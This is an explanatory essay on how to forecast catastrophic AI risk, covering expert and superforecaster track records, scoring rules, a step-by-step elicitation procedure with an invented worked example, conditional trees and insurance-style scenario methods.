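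IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on a Delphi study, in which another group of experts rated 24 AI risks separately and anonymously over several rounds, seeing their peers' reasons between rounds. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. If the 18 were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one would be 85%, whereas the institute's panel gave 0.3% for the same year.

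Much of the difference must come from the definition of catastrophe. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) covers a study whose respondents put the chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years at 20%. That could mean a million deaths, whereas a tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people. Many of the 24 risks also overlap, since a terrorist attack might count under weapons, cyberattacks and misuse. Nobody can say how much disagreement would remain if both groups answered the same question about a single endpoint.

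The headline on that article uses "one scientist in five" instead of a 20% chance, which is a different quantity. The Forecasting Research Institute made a similar mistake in the first results from its panel. It presented forecasts of how many experts would choose a given scenario as if they were the scenario's probability, and corrected the text after readers objected (see the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*).

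### Whose forecasts have held up

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that experts and superforecasters both underestimated how fast AI would improve, superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across this and three other AI tests, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

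Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical forecaster in either group did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's.

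The organisers had hoped that accuracy on the short-range questions would show whose forecasts of extinction to trust, but they found no link between people's accuracy and their views on long-term risk. AI pessimists therefore cannot use the Olympiad result, or superforecasters their long records of good scores, as proof of good judgement about extinction.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of forecasts, including his own. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most people expected less, but AI reached 94% by September. In December 2024, the median forecast from over a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in about 2054. OpenAI published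 an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the best human and AI forecasters that summer still gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one by the end of the year.

Company leaders came closer, though Todd found them slightly too optimistic. The scenario *AI 2027* also came closer, with events moving at 70% to 90% of its pace. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on output or employment. People have underestimated what AI can do but not, so far, how much it would change the economy, which is a reason to be careful about assuming that they have underestimated the danger.

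Evidence about longer forecasts is scarce because the results take years to arrive. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues revisited questions that Tetlock had put to 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups forecast which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast which borders would change.

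| Average halved Brier score | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation were clearly better than other people at forecasting it, and they raised fewer false alarms. When they thought a country was more likely than not to go nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Specialists in borders were no better than other people at forecasting border changes. Accuracy also declined as forecasts extended further into the future, about two and a half times as fast for border changes as for proliferation.

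The numbers behind this are small. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and only fifteen of the forecasters counted as specialists in proliferation. Forecasters also had to choose from eleven answers, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who thought a chance was 3% had to round it to zero. Almost two-thirds of all answers were zero.

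In 1997 the same people estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the next 25 years, the proliferation specialists gave 11% on average and the others 18%. No one used one in that time, so the specialists scored better, but so would any group that gave lower forecasts, whatever its expertise. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that the specialists would have scored worse than the others if a weapon had been used in the first ten years.

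They recommend a logarithmic score for rare disasters. This is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is again better. If a catastrophe occurs, forecasters who gave it 1% and 0.01% get almost the same halved Brier score, 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. The logarithmic score therefore penalizes the second forecaster much more for dismissing the danger.

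### A procedure for many routes

These results, and the experiments on how people judge lists, suggest the following steps. Researchers have tested some of the steps separately, but the full sequence has no track record.

1. Fix the endpoint and the date. Write down how many people must die, by when, whose count will settle it and what would make AI the cause. Otherwise two panels can give 85% and 0.3% without anyone knowing whether they disagree.
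2. Ask for the total before showing any list. Reading about the routes may change the answer, and it is then too late to find out what the person thought before. Ask for the total both as a percentage and as "1 in X", and if the two differ, ask the forecaster to choose between them.
3. Divide the possibilities so that they exclude each other, include "any other way" and "no catastrophe", and make them add up to 100%. A rule for mixed cases, such as counting each under the event that began it, stops the same deaths from appearing twice. Because people drift towards equal shares, give half the panel a form that also splits "no catastrophe" into several entries.
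4. Ask for the shared premises first, then for each route on the assumption that the premises hold. This keeps the total below the probability of the premise, and it makes people look at a number they would otherwise never see, the chance of disaster if the premise is true.
5. Ask again in the form of what must go right. The answer should be the first total subtracted from 100%. It often won't be, because a list of safeguards brings different evidence to mind from a list of dangers.
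6. Compare the totals and have the forecaster reconcile them. Averaging is quicker, but it keeps part of whatever mistake made them differ.
7. Attach indicators that will have an answer within a year or two, and ask how each answer would change the total. These are the only part of the forecast that anyone can score soon.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster estimates a 4% chance that AI will cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period starting before the end of 2050. She makes this estimate before seeing any list of possible routes.

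Suppose an interviewer then ignores the procedure and asks her about five routes, one at a time. The routes resemble those in Chin (2025), *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, which traces six kinds of disaster step by step from hazard to harm but gives no probabilities. Her answers are in the first column of figures.

| Route | Judged separately | Implied chance if safeguards fail | Judged again, if safeguards fail | Exclusive division |
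|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss of control over AI | 6% | 24% | 12% | 2% |
| Gradual loss of control | 4% | 16% | 8% | 1% |
| Disease engineered with AI | 5% | 20% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Cyberattack on power and food supplies | 3% | 12% | 6% | 0.5% |
| War brought on by an AI arms race | 5% | 20% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Any other way | | | | 1% |
| No such catastrophe | | | | 92.5% |
| Total chance of catastrophe | 21% | 16% | 10% | 7.5% |

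If the five routes were independent, the chance of escaping them all would be 0.94 × 0.96 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 79%. The chance of catastrophe by at least one route would then be 21%, five times her first answer.

Next the interviewer asks how likely companies and governments are to fail to put effective safeguards, including treaties and technical controls, around the strongest systems. All five routes depend mainly on this failure, and the interviewee gives it a 25% chance. If the routes can lead to catastrophe only when safeguards fail, her 6% for a sudden loss of control implies a 24% chance given failure, and her estimates for the other routes are also multiplied by four. The chance that at least one route leads to catastrophe is then 64% if safeguards fail, and a quarter of that, or 16%, overall.

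She thinks 64% is too high, because safeguards might fail and cause a scandal, or thousands of deaths, without killing 800 million people. She judges each route again, assuming the safeguards fail, and halves all five figures, which lowers the 64% to 38%. A quarter of that is 9.6%. She also allows a 0.5% chance of catastrophe if the safeguards hold, which adds 0.4 percentage points and brings the total to 10%. Accounting for the shared premise lowered her estimate from 21% to 16%, and revising her answers after seeing what they implied lowered it to 10%.

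When she divides 100% among mutually exclusive possibilities, she gives the six kinds of catastrophe a total of 7.5%. Finally, the interviewer asks what must go right. Humanity avoids the catastrophe if the safeguards hold, or if they fail and people contain the damage. She gives the safeguards an 80% chance of holding and, if they fail, people a 70% chance of containing the damage. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 80% + 20% × 70%, or 94%, which leaves a 6% chance of catastrophe.

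She has totals of 4%, 10%, 7.5% and 6% from the four parts of the procedure. They differ mostly because she gave both 25% and 20% for the chance that safeguards fail, and both 38% and 30% for the chance that failure leads to catastrophe. She settles on 22% and 30%, which gives 6.6%, or 7% once she adds the small chance of catastrophe even if safeguards hold. She also has to explain why this is above her original 4%. If she says she had forgotten about war, she has learned something from the list. If she can't name anything new, the list has probably just made disaster easier to imagine, and she should move back towards 4%.

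As an indicator, the interviewer asks whether an AI system will escape its owner's control and cause more than ten billion dollars of damage by the end of 2028. She gives this a 20% chance, and would raise her total to 15% if it happened and lower it to 5% if it didn't. These figures are consistent with her current total of 7%, since 20% × 15% + 80% × 5% = 7%.

### Conditional trees

A forecasting question is a useful indicator only if its answer would change somebody's mind, and the answers to most questions about AI on forecasting websites would not. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published a method for finding better questions, called conditional trees. An expert starts from the final question, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and works back to earlier events that would make that outcome more or less likely. The result is a branching diagram with a probability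 for each event and a probability of the final outcome at the end of each branch.

The institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who came up with 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how they would change their forecasts of extinction after each possible answer. Of the questions from the trees, those that would have answers by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

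This method measures how much people expect to change their minds, and they may be wrong about that. In 2023 the sceptical and concerned groups looked for questions whose answers would bring them together by 2030, but even the best would have closed only a small part of the gap. The trees can also become too big for people to fill in, since ten yes-or-no events produce 1,024 branches.

AI models could fill in a tree of that size, and the institute's dashboard already uses them for simple conditional forecasts. On the condition that AI progressed faster over the next six months than each model had forecast, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. But Alexander reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

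He also describes a trap in using such forecasts to choose a policy. Forecasters might think catastrophe more likely if governments pass strict AI laws by 2028, even if the laws do no harm, because governments might pass them after a frightening accident had already shown that AI was dangerous. Separating the effect of the law from the effect of the accident requires more branches, including one with the accident and no law. To test whether models can do this, researchers at the institute use a computer strategy game, in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

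### Dark Speculation

A conditional tree, like a fault tree, contains only events that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes an ongoing process for thinking of more. One team writes detailed stories of catastrophes that have never happened. A separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers then combine the results, and the process repeats.

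The model comes from insurance, where the total loss over a period t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the random number of catastrophes in the period, and each Z is the loss from one of them. If a kind of catastrophe happens once in fifty years on average and costs $100 billion each time, the expected loss is $2 billion a year. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies on history alone counts only the first group. Each round of stories should move some events from the third group into the second. Trying to shrink the third group this way is better than asking people to guess its size once and never revising the guess.

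In 2024 an American programme for terrorism insurance asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with a given wind. It didn't ask them to estimate the probability of such an attack. Records of property values and medical costs help underwriters estimate the losses, but they have no comparable records for estimating the chance that an AI system will do something for the first time.

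Detailed stories also misled Tetlock's most open-minded experts in the exercise on Canada. Keeping the underwriters separate from the writers is sensible, because people who have invented a disaster have a stake in it. But the underwriters still have to read the story, and details such as a street corner and a wind speed make it more vivid but less likely. Carpenter and colleagues think detail can have the opposite effect, since it shows how many things would have to happen and where someone could intervene. Either could be true, and comparing underwriters who read long and short versions of the same scenario could test this. Their paper gives a mathematical argument for the process but reports no trial of it.

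If the stories overlap, adding up their probabilities counts some disasters twice, so the process would need the same rule for mixed cases as any other list. Insurance depends on someone surviving to pay for the loss, so it suits a failed power grid much better than extinction.

### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Many people think governments should ignore such probabilities. The best evidence for this view is the public's answers about AI. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 166 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means fewer than 300, and no single policy makes sense for both. Some scholars go further and argue that small disturbances can change history so much that nobody can forecast decades ahead, however they phrase the question.

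The usual reply is that governments make this judgement whether or not they write it down, since a government that spends nothing on preventing a catastrophe is acting as if the chance were very small. This is true, but people give a printed figure more authority than a hunch, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found when it had to disown the reactor study's figure for overall risk.

Many decisions don't need a precise probability. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% differ by a factor of eight, but they correspond to about 30 million and 250 million expected deaths, and either would justify spending far more than the world now does on preventing such a disaster. People who accept either figure can therefore ask what would reduce the danger without first settling which is right. The weakness of this argument is that both groups answered in percentages, which may have pushed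 both figures up.

Comparisons are less affected when a forecaster's estimates are all too high or too low. If her figures are all ten times too high, she will still be right about which of two safety measures removes more of the risk. The error cancels only if it affects both figures equally, which an interviewer can make more likely by asking about both measures in the same format.

The proliferation specialists' record over 25 years shows that forecasting decades ahead is sometimes possible. But Tetlock and colleagues concede that they picked slow-moving questions from a fairly quiet period to give the forecasters a chance. How soon AI will be capable of something is a fast-moving question, and forecasters have done badly on it.

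Rowe and Beard, who reviewed methods for estimating existential risk, suggest that people should state both a probability and how confident they are in it. The forecaster in the worked example might say 7% and add that a single bad accident would move her to 15%. A minister who hears both numbers knows that the estimate is fragile and what to watch for. More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability of that at 1% and the experts put it at 9%.
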